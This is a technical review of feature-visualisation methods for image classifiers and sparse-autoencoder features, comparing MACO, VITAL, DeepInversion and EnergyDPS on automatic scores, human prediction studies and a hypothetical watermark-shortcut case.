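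### Why the sampler is approximate

An exact sampler would need a different gradient in step 5. With an ideal diffusion model, $\hat x_0$ is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. EnergyDPS computes the score of this average image. The exact correction is instead the gradient of

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_i\big]$$

which averages over the possible clean images after scoring each one. Suppose that a noisy image could equally well come from a photograph with a score of 0 or one with a score of 10, that their blend scores 2, and that $\beta = 1$. The exact quantity is $\log\frac{1 + e^{10}}{2} = 9.3$, but EnergyDPS uses 2. The difference shrinks as the noise disappears, because fewer clean images remain possible. By then, however, the process has already settled the overall layout of the picture.

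Zhou and colleagues prove that a sampler with the exact correction would produce the tilted distribution, and they call the gradient in EnergyDPS a plug-in approximation. In their main text, however, they claim to have proved that EnergyDPS itself is faithful under mild conditions. One could train another network to estimate the exact correction, but it would need retraining for every feature and every value of $\beta$, and an SAE often has thousands of features.

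On the mixture of four Gaussians, EnergyDPS stayed closer to $p$ than top-scoring samples or regularised optimisation did at all three average scores. EnergyDPS had an advantage in this test because it received the exact slopes of the mixture instead of a network's estimates. The regulariser rewarded points for lying higher up, which is unrelated to $p$. The comparison therefore shows the harm an unsuitable prior can do, but not how a well-chosen regulariser would perform.

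### What sampling costs

Each image requires many denoising steps, and every step includes a forward and a backward pass through two networks. Zhou and colleagues measured the time and peak memory per image on one H100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory:

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset search | 4,252 s | 3,865 MiB |
| MACO | 48 s | 7,765 MiB |
| DiffExplainer | 217 s | 26,471 MiB |
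| EnergyDPS | 96 s | 14,567 MiB |

EnergyDPS takes twice as long as MACO and needs nearly twice the memory. A user also needs several samples to see a distribution, and generating four one after another would take more than six minutes. DiffExplainer can reuse its optimised prompt for further images, so most of its computation probably happens only once per unit. The figure for dataset search covers a complete scan of ImageNet, but a single scan could record the top photographs for thousands of features, so the computation per feature would be very small.

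A less obvious drawback is that the method depends on the diffusion model. The tilt multiplies the model's probabilities, so it can't produce an image that the model gives zero probability, however strongly that image would activate the unit. Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet model with one trained on 70,000 images of faces, and the automatic quality scores fell. Users therefore have to choose a model that covers whatever the unit might respond to, often before they know what that is.

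## Automatic scores and tests with people

Nobody knows what the correct visualisation of the class "ostrich" looks like, so researchers can't grade a method by comparing its images against it. Instead, they use automatic scores and tests with people. Most of the scores measure how well a network recognises the images or how closely the images resemble photographs. In some of the tests, people judge whether an image is clear. Others measure whether an image helps people predict what the network will do.

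### What the scores reward

The simplest score is accuracy on the visualised network, which is the share of images that the network assigns to the class they are meant to show. A good class visualisation should usually pass this test, but passing it proves little, because CaffeNet also labelled its unrecognisable noise "bell pepper".

Transfer accuracy measures how often other classifiers give the images the intended label. Fel and colleagues use six classifiers, including VGG16, Xception and DenseNet. Noise that exploits one network's weaknesses often fails to fool another, so this score favours patterns that several networks use as evidence for the class. It also penalises images that show features used only by the network under study. If that network recognises padlocks partly by the wood behind them and the others don't, an image that faithfully shows the wood will score badly.

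The plausibility score in the same paper measures the distance from a visualisation $x$ to the nearest photograph $x_i$ of its class, using the activations $f$ in a network's intermediate layers:

$$\min_i \lVert f(x) - f(x_i)\rVert$$

Lower values are better, and an exact copy of one of the photographs would score 0.

FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, summarises the features of the photographs by their mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those of the synthetic images by $\mu_s$ and $\Sigma_s$:

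$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, the FID is $(\mu_r-\mu_s)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_s)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the photographs have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. A set of very similar synthetic images with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an FID of 2.25, and so does a varied set with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2. A poor FID can therefore result from a lack of variety or from unnatural content.

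FID also depends on the scale of the features, so doubling every feature would quadruple it. VITAL's images have an FID of 0.27 with the features of DenseNet121 and 147 with those of ViT-L-32, but this difference doesn't show which images are better. FID values are comparable only if they are computed with the same features, and preferably from similar numbers of images.

CLIP zero-shot accuracy measures how often CLIP assigns an image to its intended class. Görgün and colleagues put each class name into 80 phrases, such as "a photo of a" followed by the name, and average CLIP's text embeddings of the phrases. An image counts as correct if its embedding is closer in direction to the average for its class than to the average for any other. A high score means the images are recognisable to a model that was not used to make them.

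These scores can help identify images that are noisy or hard to recognise, but a good score doesn't establish faithfulness. An ordinary photograph of an ostrich would do well on nearly all of them, even if someone had picked it without running the network. Fel and colleagues consider each of their three scores insufficient alone and recommend using them together, which helps detect noisy images but would still let the ostrich photograph pass.

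### The benchmark in the MACO paper

Fel and colleagues scored 500 class visualisations, each made by maximising a class logit. They calculated FID using features from a separate network, Inception v3. The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the six other classifiers.

| Network | Method | Plausibility | FID | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1,473 | 231 | 64–96% |
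| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1,815 | 250 | 25–61% |
| ViT | MACO | 1,097 | 242 | 48–84% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1,817 | 258 | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1,248 | 313 | 82–97% |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1,837 | 318 | 20–64% |

MACO is ahead throughout, but how far ahead depends heavily on the score. On ResNetV2 the two methods have almost the same FID, while all six classifiers recognised MACO's images far more often. The FID values here all use the same features, so one can also compare them between networks. MACO's ResNetV2 images have the worst FID of its three sets but the best transfer accuracy, so images can evidently be easy to classify and still be statistically unlike photographs.

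MACO's plausibility score on FlexiViT is 1,473 in this benchmark but 572 in the same paper's ablation, so the two calculations must differ in some setting.

Fel and colleagues left out methods with a learned image prior because, they argued, such a prior would inevitably improve FID and plausibility. A similar objection applies to VITAL's scores because, although it has no learned prior, it makes each image match the activations of 50 photographs.

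### VITAL against three older methods

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion. They made three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The FID values below use the features of the visualised network. The rows for photographs show how well CLIP labels real images that the network classifies correctly.

| Network | Images | Accuracy | FID | CLIP, top label | CLIP, top five |
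|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Fourier | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% | 29.7% |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100.0% | 36 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| ResNet50 | Photographs | | | 69.1% | 92.2% |
| ViT-L-16 | Fourier | 25.3% | 991 | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.3% | 947 | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.8% | 126 | 68.2% | 92.8% |
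| ViT-L-16 | Photographs | | | 64.8% | 89.3% |
| ViT-L-32 | Fourier | 17.0% | 1,983 | 10.3% | 28.1% |
| ViT-L-32 | MACO | 24.9% | 2,319 | 17.5% | 37.2% |
| ViT-L-32 | VITAL | 89.6% | 147 | 56.0% | 85.5% |
| ViT-L-32 | Photographs | | | 65.8% | 90.0% |

DeepInversion has no results for the two transformers because they lack the stored statistics it needs.

On ResNet50, DeepInversion scores slightly better than VITAL on accuracy and clearly better on FID. Görgün and colleagues find its accuracy unsurprising because it optimises the class score directly. But the Fourier method and MACO also do that, and the network classified most of their images as something else. A better explanation may be that DeepInversion usually maximises the log-probability, which also lowers the logits of other classes. MACO raises only the target's logit, and does so on small crops, whereas the accuracy test uses the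 whole image.

The FID result is less informative than it looks, because both methods optimise something close to FID. On ResNet50, FID uses features from the layer just before the class scores, which contains the channel averages of the last block. DeepInversion's objective includes the mean and variance of each channel, and a perfect match in VITAL would reproduce the average channel values of its references. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID aligns with their objective.

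CLIP is the more independent check, since no method in the comparison optimises its score. VITAL scores more than twice as high as DeepInversion on ResNet50. The gap is wider on DenseNet121, where VITAL scores 58.7% and DeepInversion 10.0%. The check isn't fully independent, because VITAL takes its statistics from photographs of the class, and CLIP is good at recognising photographs of common things.

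On ViT-L-16, VITAL's images score even higher than real photographs in CLIP accuracy. They can hardly be more realistic than photographs, and Görgün and colleagues compare some of them to Manet's paintings. They probably score higher because VITAL averages the activations of many photographs and keeps what is typical of the class, while a real photograph may show the object partly hidden or from an odd angle. CLIP accuracy therefore measures how easily an image can be labelled rather than how natural it looks.

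The gap between accuracy and clarity is even wider for Plug-In Inversion, another baseline in the supplement, which relies on random transformations of the image. It reached 100% accuracy on all five networks in the comparison, including ViT-L-32, where VITAL reached 89.6%. Yet CLIP recognised only 38.5% of its images from ViT-L-32 and 2.0% of those from ConvNeXt.

The paper reports FID inconsistently. According to the main text, all the values use ResNet50's features, but the main table uses each network's own features. The supplement gives both sets of values, and the choice of features can change which method ranks higher. For ViT-L-32, MACO has a worse FID than the Fourier method with the transformer's own features (2,319 against 1,983) but a better one with ResNet50's (281 against 332). MACO's advantage over the Fourier method, mentioned earlier, also falls from four of the five networks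 to two with the networks' own features. VITAL beats both older methods with either set of features. On DenseNet121, it has a worse FID than DeepInversion with the network's own features (0.27 against 0.20) but a better one with ResNet50's (79 against 93).

### Five dog breeds on one map

Görgün and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot ResNet50's penultimate-layer features for photographs and synthetic images of five dog breeds. The photographs formed a separate cluster for each breed. The images from the Fourier-based methods collapsed onto a single point away from all the clusters. DeepInversion's images fell in the right clusters, and VITAL's fell near the centres of those clusters.

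This map illustrates the accuracy results well but adds little independent support, because it uses nearly the same features that VITAL matches. A successful VITAL image should therefore land near the average of its class almost by definition. A large gap on a t-SNE map also isn't a reliable measure of distance. DeepInversion is the most interesting case, because Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in its images even though the network placed them among the right breeds.

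### Two results for MACO that do not fit together

ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the MACO images that Görgün and colleagues made from it. Fel and colleagues made images from ResNetV2 and report that six other networks recognised 82–97% of them. The discrepancy is large, since one would normally expect a network to recognise images made from it more often than other networks do.

| | Fel and colleagues | Görgün and colleagues |
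|---|---|---|
| Visualised network | ResNetV2 | ResNet50 |
| Network that labels the images | Six others | The same ResNet50 |
| Accuracy | 82–97% | 29.4% |
| Image width | 512 pixels | 224 pixels |
| Number of images | 500 | 3,000 |
| Optimiser | NAdam | Adam |
| Learning rate | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Resolution probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because its effect seems to run in the opposite direction. When Görgün and colleagues also ran MACO at 1,024 pixels, they found the images easier to read, but accuracy fell to 2.1%. If accuracy changes steadily with size, 512-pixel images would score between 2% and 29% in their implementation.

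The choice of classes can't explain the whole gap either. Even if the 500 images showed 500 different classes and MACO would have failed completely on the other 500, an accuracy of 82–97% on the first half would still give 41–48% overall.

Cropping might contribute. Both groups used random crops and noise with the same settings during the search. An object that fills a crop a quarter as wide as the image takes up only a quarter of the finished picture's width. For FID, Fel and colleagues cut their images down to the central 299 pixels, where the same object would take up 43% of the width. They describe this step only for FID, so it is unclear whether the six classifiers were given whole images or central crops, in which the objects would be larger relative to the image and probably easier to classify.

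The choice of network could explain much of the difference. With the same code, Görgün and colleagues got accuracies ranging from 9% on DenseNet121 to 66% on ConvNeXt. ResNetV2 differs from ResNet50 in its layer arrangement and weights, so MACO may work better on it.

That leaves the implementation, including the optimiser and the way each program scales colour values before they reach the network. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* got a top-1 accuracy of 0.92 with MACO on a ResNet-50. It targeted six neurons instead of a logit, but the result at least shows that MACO can work on this architecture.

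Running both programs on the same network, with whole images as input, would show whether the 29% comes from MACO itself or from one implementation of it. Until then, it is better read as the result of one implementation. The same doubt applies to VITAL's lead on CLIP and in the studies with people, because those comparisons may have used weaker MACO images than the method can produce.

In the supplement's examples of these failures, ResNet50 gave one MACO image of a tiger a probability of 58% for "tiger" and 16% for "apiary", a place where people keep bees. It labelled the image for "Maltese dog" as "silky terrier", with "coral reef" second. Görgün and colleagues attribute such predictions to irrelevant features in the images.

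### Scores for units without a name

Most inner neurons and SAE features have no label, so accuracy and CLIP's class names can't be used for them. Görgün and colleagues instead measured how strongly the images activate their target. For 90 neurons in ResNet50, they compared synthetic images with the 50 photographs that activate each neuron most.

One of their two measures, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph from this set. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The other is the difference in average activation between synthetic images and photographs, which was positive for VITAL and negative for the other two. VITAL's images therefore activated the neurons about as well as the best photographs did, and MACO's usually did worse. This is odd for a method that maximises activation,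 and the small crops may again be the cause, since the test uses the whole image. (It could also be another sign of the implementation problem.)

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen SAE features of DINOv3. They tuned each method to reach an activation similar to that of the four top-activating photographs, so that no method could score higher by giving up activation for better-looking images. They then measured image quality with two scores that need no reference picture. QualiCLIP uses a model based on CLIP, and NRQM comes from research on enlarging low-resolution photographs. Higher values are better on both.

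| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |

EnergyDPS scores clearly highest on QualiCLIP. In the paper's table, its NRQM score is far higher than MACO's and practically equal to DiffExplainer's, but the paper's text describes it as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's. That description does fit feature 9863, which the paper lists separately and for which EnergyDPS scored 8.86, MACO 8.16 and DiffExplainer 3.89.

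Neither score involves the feature under study. A sharp photograph of the wrong object would score well on both, and a diffusion model trained on photographs tends to produce sharp, natural pictures whatever the target. The matched activations are therefore the only evidence in this table that the images relate to the feature. Zhou and colleagues discuss VITAL but did not include it among the baselines. The comparison also covered no classifier outputs, so these results can't show whether EnergyDPS or VITAL makes better class visualisations.

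### Can people predict what the network prefers?

In a prediction test, a person studies images meant to show what a unit responds to, then says which of two new pictures activates it more. The unit's measured activations determine the correct answer, so an attractive image that misrepresents the unit should not help.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* used such a test in 2020 and found photographs more helpful than synthetic images. The two new pictures in that test were different photographs, so participants could choose correctly by using a feature that merely accompanies the cause of the activation, such as the branch under a bird.

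In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, the same group (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) designed a test that ought to favour synthetic images. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1, and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. In one copy the square lay where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. For example, if the channel responds to a bird in the photograph, covering the branch beneath it should matter little, and a synthetic reference image that isolates the bird should help people see this.

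Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, did the task under different conditions. One group saw nine synthetic images made with the 2017 Fourier method as references, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw a mixture. A fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and the last saw no references. The first two authors also did the task under all five conditions as experts.

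| References | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. All the references helped a little, and synthetic images helped no more than photographs. Simple rules that ignore the references did nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose hidden patch had less contrast.

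People who saw synthetic images also agreed with one another less (Cohen's kappa of 0.14) than people who saw photographs (0.33). This kappa has the same scale as the one in the pathology study. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that photographs give people more consistent information because people are used to them.

This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that optimised images show causes that photographs can't, at least for the 2017 method and this network, but it doesn't rule out a benefit in other cases. A fixed-size square can't always cover exactly the part of an image that matters. Results also varied widely between channels, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation.

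### The prediction test for MACO

Fel and colleagues adapted this test for classes and newer networks. The analysis covered 174 people, who judged images for 19 classes in VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. One group saw Fourier images, two groups saw MACO images with or without the transparency map, and a control group saw neither type.

The placement of the squares was changed after a pilot with 42 people. In the pilot, the square that left the activation highest often landed on the background, which made the answer so obvious that people without any references got 83% right. In the main study, this square always covered another object or a different part of the same object.

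People who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw Fourier images or none. The Fourier group didn't differ significantly from the control group. Fel and colleagues report that, relative to the control group, MACO images added 0.92 to the log-odds without the transparency map and 0.69 with it. Their figures imply an addition of about 0.26 for Fourier images. A person who gets 60% right without references would therefore get about 79% with MACO images alone, 75% with MACO images and the transparency map, and 66% with Fourier images. Fourier images may still help, but the study couldn't distinguish their smaller benefit from chance. The transparency map made no significant difference. ViT was harder to predict than either convolutional network.

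This is the best evidence that people can learn something about the network from MACO's images, because it measures prediction and includes a control group. But no group saw photographs, which tied with the Fourier method in 2021, so we don't know whether MACO beats them. No group saw only the name of the class, either. Someone who recognises broccoli in a MACO image can choose the copy in which the broccoli is visible, but the word "broccoli" might have helped them just as much.

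### Rating and naming images

The main study of VITAL measures something different. Görgün and colleagues gave 58 volunteers three tasks:

1. Read the name of a class and rate from 1 to 5 how well an image shows it. There were ten classes.
2. Look at crops of photographs that strongly activate an inner neuron, and rate how well a synthetic image reflects them. There were ten neurons, and the only competitor was MACO.
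3. Look at an image without any label and describe it in a word or a short phrase.

For the last task, a text model measured how close each description was to the true class name. Participants chose one of three sets of nine questions. Each set showed any given class with only one method, so participants could not recognise an ostrich in one method's image from having already seen it in another's.

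VITAL did best on all three tasks. According to Görgün and colleagues, it received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods on the first two tasks. On the third, VITAL's median similarity between the descriptions and the class names was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. At the fifth percentile, similarity was close to 0.5 for VITAL and about 0.25 for the other methods.

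The third task is the most convincing, because the label doesn't suggest the answer. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that it does in the first task. The second task has a more serious problem. For an inner neuron, VITAL uses the image patches that activate it most as references, and participants judged how well the result resembled such patches. The task therefore favours VITAL over MACO, which doesn't use such patches, for reproducing its source material, whether or not the neuron uses all of it.

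The study shows that VITAL's images are much easier to recognise, which helps someone who has to read hundreds of them. But in none of the three tasks did participants have to predict what ResNet50 would do. A person can quickly and correctly name an image "hamburger" without learning whether the network relies on the bun, the filling or the plate.

Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller study of the same kind, with four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, as raters. For each of the 100 SAE features, the raters saw four images from one method at a time, without knowing which method it was. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was on a scale from 1 to 4.

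| Method | People | GPT | Gemini | Variance of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 0.292 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 0.264 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 0.251 |

The last column measures how much the descriptions differed in CLIP's text embedding, with more weight on those with high ratings. All the raters found EnergyDPS clearest on average, by at least half a point. Their descriptions for EnergyDPS agreed only about 5% better than those for DiffExplainer. With four people, this is a pilot study, as Zhou and colleagues call it, and the AI ratings are a doubtful substitute for more people. For example, Gemini rated MACO well above DiffExplainer, while the people saw almost no difference.

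Raters can also agree with each other and be wrong about the feature. If the diffusion model puts grass under every animal, they may well agree that the feature responds to grass, even if it doesn't. The study would have been stronger if it had used the raters' descriptions to predict the feature's activation on new photographs.

### Prediction tests from 2025 and 2026

In the supplement to the VITAL paper, Görgün and colleagues report a second study, with 42 people, that does use prediction. It followed the protocol of the two occlusion studies and used four classes and nine inner neurons of ResNet50.

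| Method | Correct, classes | Correct, inner neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

The differences are smaller than in the rating tasks. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for classes and 126 for inner neurons. If those counts are right, VITAL beat MACO by three answers on classes and eight on inner neurons, and MACO beat the Fourier method by one and two respectively. These gaps could easily be due to chance, particularly for classes. People were somewhat more confident with VITAL, at 2.81 out of 3 for classes, against 2.62 for DeepInversion and 2.51 for MACO.

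The test may also have been too easy. Even with the Fourier images, people got about 90% right, compared with 67% in the 2021 study. No group took the test without references, so we can't tell how much of this success came from the images. People can score high without references, as in the pilot for the MACO study, where they got 83% right.

A larger prediction test appeared in 2026, but with an AI model as the judge. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied SAE features of two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They make their images by editing photographs. Let $h_p$ be the activations of one patch of a photograph, $z_{p,k}$ the strength of feature $k$ there and $w_k$ the feature's direction. They change the patch to

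$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k$$

and a separately trained decoder turns the altered activations back into an image. With $\gamma = 0$ the feature disappears, and with $\gamma = 3$ it is three times as strong. Comparing the two reconstructions is meant to show which visual property the feature controls. In one example, strengthening a feature made a bird's tail whiter, which the top photographs alone had not made clear.

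For each of 1,000 features, the judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, received some form of explanation and then five pairs of new photographs. The photographs in a pair were similar overall but differed strongly in how much they activated the feature. The table gives the share of correct choices for DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet.

| Explanation | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
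| Text description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top photographs and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top photographs and weakly activating ones | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The reconstructions helped with birds, where features are subtle, and slightly hurt on ImageNet. Adding photographs that hardly activate the feature helped more in both cases and requires no image synthesis. Gu and colleagues found that the full combination beat photographs alone in seven of eight pairings of dataset and vision model, usually by one or two percentage points.

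The explanations in this test were edited photographs, so the results don't carry over directly to MACO, VITAL or EnergyDPS. An AI judge may also use images differently from a person. But the design would suit those methods well, because it compares synthetic images with a strong baseline of photographs and checks the judge's answers against the network's output. It also allows researchers to check whether the images have the intended effect on the network. When Gu and colleagues changed single patch features, the monitored feature moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

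## What in the image comes from the network

A class visualisation mixes the network's response with whatever the method brings in to make the image readable.

| Method | What it brings in | The same for every class? |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier (2017) | Weights that fall with frequency, the colour covariance of the training images, small random transformations | Yes |
| MACO | The average strength of each wave in ImageNet, random crops and noise | Yes |
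| DeepInversion | The mean and variance of each channel over the training data, penalties on the pixels | Yes |
| VITAL | The activations of 50 photographs of the class, weak penalties on the pixels | No |
| EnergyDPS | A diffusion model trained on photographs | Yes |

MACO fixes half of the numbers that describe an image, and it uses the same values for a horse as for an ostrich. If two MACO images from one network show different objects, the difference must therefore come from the network or the random start. This also holds for the Fourier method and largely for DeepInversion, which uses statistics stored in the network. VITAL's photographs change with the class, so they could account for much of the difference between its horse and its ostrich. EnergyDPS uses the same diffusion model for every unit, but that model has learned which things appear together. Once the unit's gradient has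 produced something like a horse, the diffusion model can add grass and a sky that have no effect on the unit.

The people who develop the methods also shape the images. According to an essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, the program adjusts the pixels to raise an activation, and researchers adjust the program until the images make sense to them. Clear images are therefore weak evidence that networks learn features people can understand. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) report that for one figure they stopped the searches after 6, 32 or 512 steps, depending on what looked best. They note that there is no principled way to choose.

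### A classifier that recognises horses by a watermark

Suppose 60% of the horse photographs in a training set carry a photographer's watermark, and hardly any other photographs do. One channel in the classifier detects the watermark and has a large weight for "horse". Another channel detects horses' bodies, but its weight for "horse" is zero, and it has nonzero weights only for other classes, such as "cart". The following predictions are based on how the methods work, not on experiments.

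The Fourier method should fill the image with fragments of lettering. It should not produce a horse, because making a patch more horse-like doesn't change the score. The lettering may be too blurred to read, because letters consist of thin strokes and the method builds up fine detail slowly. A viewer would probably notice that something is wrong but not know what it is.

MACO should show much the same thing. Its fixed magnitudes limit the total amount of fine detail, but the optimisation can concentrate that detail in the letters. The transparency map should then hide much of the cloudy material between the letters.

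DeepInversion should also produce the watermark without a horse. The class loss strengthens the watermark, but the statistics term weakens it because the mark would be more common in a generated batch than in the training data. With 1,000 classes of equal size, 0.06% of all training photographs carry the mark. In a batch of 64 images with one for the horse class, it would appear in 1.6% of the images, or 26 times as often.

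VITAL should produce an image of a complete horse with a faint watermark somewhere, because all 50 reference photographs contain a horse and about 30 contain the watermark. If the watermark produces a peak of 10 in its channel and the photographs without it produce 0, the averaged list has a peak of 6. People and CLIP would both identify the image as a horse, and so would the classifier, since the image's logit should match the photographs' average. VITAL would probably score best on all these measures, although its image would be the most misleading. With relevance weighting, the horse's body should disappear and the watermark should remain.

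**EnergyDPS** samples should show whatever usually accompanies the watermark in the diffusion model's training photographs. If nine in ten watermarked photographs show horses, about nine in ten strongly activating samples should show a horse with a watermark. A careful viewer might notice that all of these samples have the watermark but some have no horse. If the watermark never appears in the training photographs, the diffusion model gives watermarked images almost no probability, so the samples would probably activate the class only weakly or look distorted.

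VITAL fails here because its standard class image doesn't depend on the class weights $w_k^c$. The loss compares activations up to the last block, and the weights come after that. Swapping the weights of "horse" and "teapot" would not change the horse image that VITAL produces from the same 50 photographs. The image shows how the network's layers represent horse photographs, but not which parts of that representation contribute to the "horse" score.

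One could run this test by stamping a mark on the photographs of one class, training a classifier, and confirming that its score falls when the mark is removed. Görgün and colleagues report no such test, and the main texts of the MACO and EnergyDPS papers don't describe one either.

The most relevant evidence in the VITAL paper comes from visualising units below the class output. Görgün and colleagues used CRAFT, which splits a layer's activations into a few directions, to find five concepts for each of several classes in ResNet50. They used VITAL to visualise each concept separately. The concepts included grass for "rabbit" and water for "bear". For "pineapple", the most relevant neurons in the penultimate layer included detectors of groups of fruit. Görgün and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, since many of the training photographs show such groups. Visualising these smaller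 units can therefore separate a background cue from the object. Görgün and colleagues don't report removing the grass or the other fruit from photographs to check how much the classifier relies on them.

### The content that photographs and generators supply

Fel and colleagues reject generator networks as priors because, in their view, one can't then separate what the network under study contributes to the image from what the generator contributes. Görgün and colleagues raise the same objection. It also applies to VITAL, because the horse in its image could have come from the photographs it uses.

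VITAL's photographs influence the image only through the network's activations, a defence that generators lack. If the first layer discarded colour, a brown horse and a green horse would produce the same activations, and the loss could not favour brown. But early layers probably discard little. ResNet50's first convolution turns 150,528 colour values into 802,816 activations, which leaves plenty of room to encode colours and textures that don't matter to the class.

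Relevance weighting is a better defence because it restores the class weights to the calculation, but VITAL's standard class images don't use it. Görgün and colleagues suggest that relevance would be most useful for class images from self-supervised networks, which train without labels and usually learn more than one distinguishing feature of an object.

Relevance weighting can remove irrelevant content, but it can't add a cue that the references lack. If a cue appears in 2% of a class's photographs, the chance that 50 random references all miss it is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. If one reference contains it, averaging reduces its peak to a fiftieth. Activation maximisation can find a cue without an example of it, which is an advantage when the purpose is to discover something unexpected.

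Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for using natural images as the reference space for EnergyDPS. People can inspect natural images directly, and the network under study is itself a model of natural images, so translating a feature into them should lose little. Translating it into text would lose whatever is hard to put into words. They don't claim that realism is the same as interpretability, and they would use a different reference space where people can't read the raw data. For example, in full-waveform inversion, which reconstructs a map of wave speeds from recorded waves, they would define the prior over the maps instead of the recordings.

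This is a good argument for preferring photographs to static or to text, but it doesn't show which parts of a given sample come from the unit. One of Zhou and colleagues' experiments shows how much of an image the unit can leave undetermined. They guided EnergyDPS with an SAE feature and with CLIP's score for a fixed text at the same time. In the four images they show, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41, and the images changed completely. Zhou and colleagues conclude that guidance from an outside task can override the feature's own meaning. The experiment also shows that very different pictures can activate a feature about equally strongly, so a high activation doesn't prove that the feature is responsible for everything in the picture. Some of the content could come from the diffusion model without anyone noticing.

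Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural evidence. The high-frequency patterns that activation maximisation finds are an obvious candidate for such evidence. If a classifier relied on one of these patterns, a diffusion model trained on photographs might smooth it away or replace it with something more ordinary.

Writing about MACO, Fel and colleagues similarly concede that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network effectively. They also say that their automatic scores don't show whether the images help people. Yet they partly blame a lack of realism for the poor results of earlier visualisations in studies with people. These claims are compatible, because a person learns little from an image that looks like noise, but a realistic image of a horse doesn't help if the network is relying on the watermark.

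### Does the network process synthetic images like photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues object to optimised images for a different reason. Geirhos and colleagues argue that if an image is meant to explain how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do, and not only the final "cat" output. They tested this on InceptionV1 with the 2017 Fourier method:

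1. Choose ten classes at random and make ten visualisations of each.
2. Run the visualisations and a set of correctly classified photographs through the network, and record the activations in every layer.
3. In each layer, compare pairs of images by Spearman correlation. This ranks the activations of each image from weakest to strongest and measures how well the two rankings agree.
4. Average the correlations for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class ($\rho_{\text{same}}$), two photographs of different classes ($\rho_{\text{diff}}$), and a photograph with a visualisation of its class ($\rho_{\text{vis}}$).
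5. Put the last average on a scale set by the other two:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

A similarity of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if photographs of a class have a correlation of 0.30 with each other and 0.20 with photographs of other classes, a visualisation with a correlation of 0.22 with photographs of its class has a similarity of 0.2. Comparing every possible pair would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues used a sample.

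Similarity was roughly zero in the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. It rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

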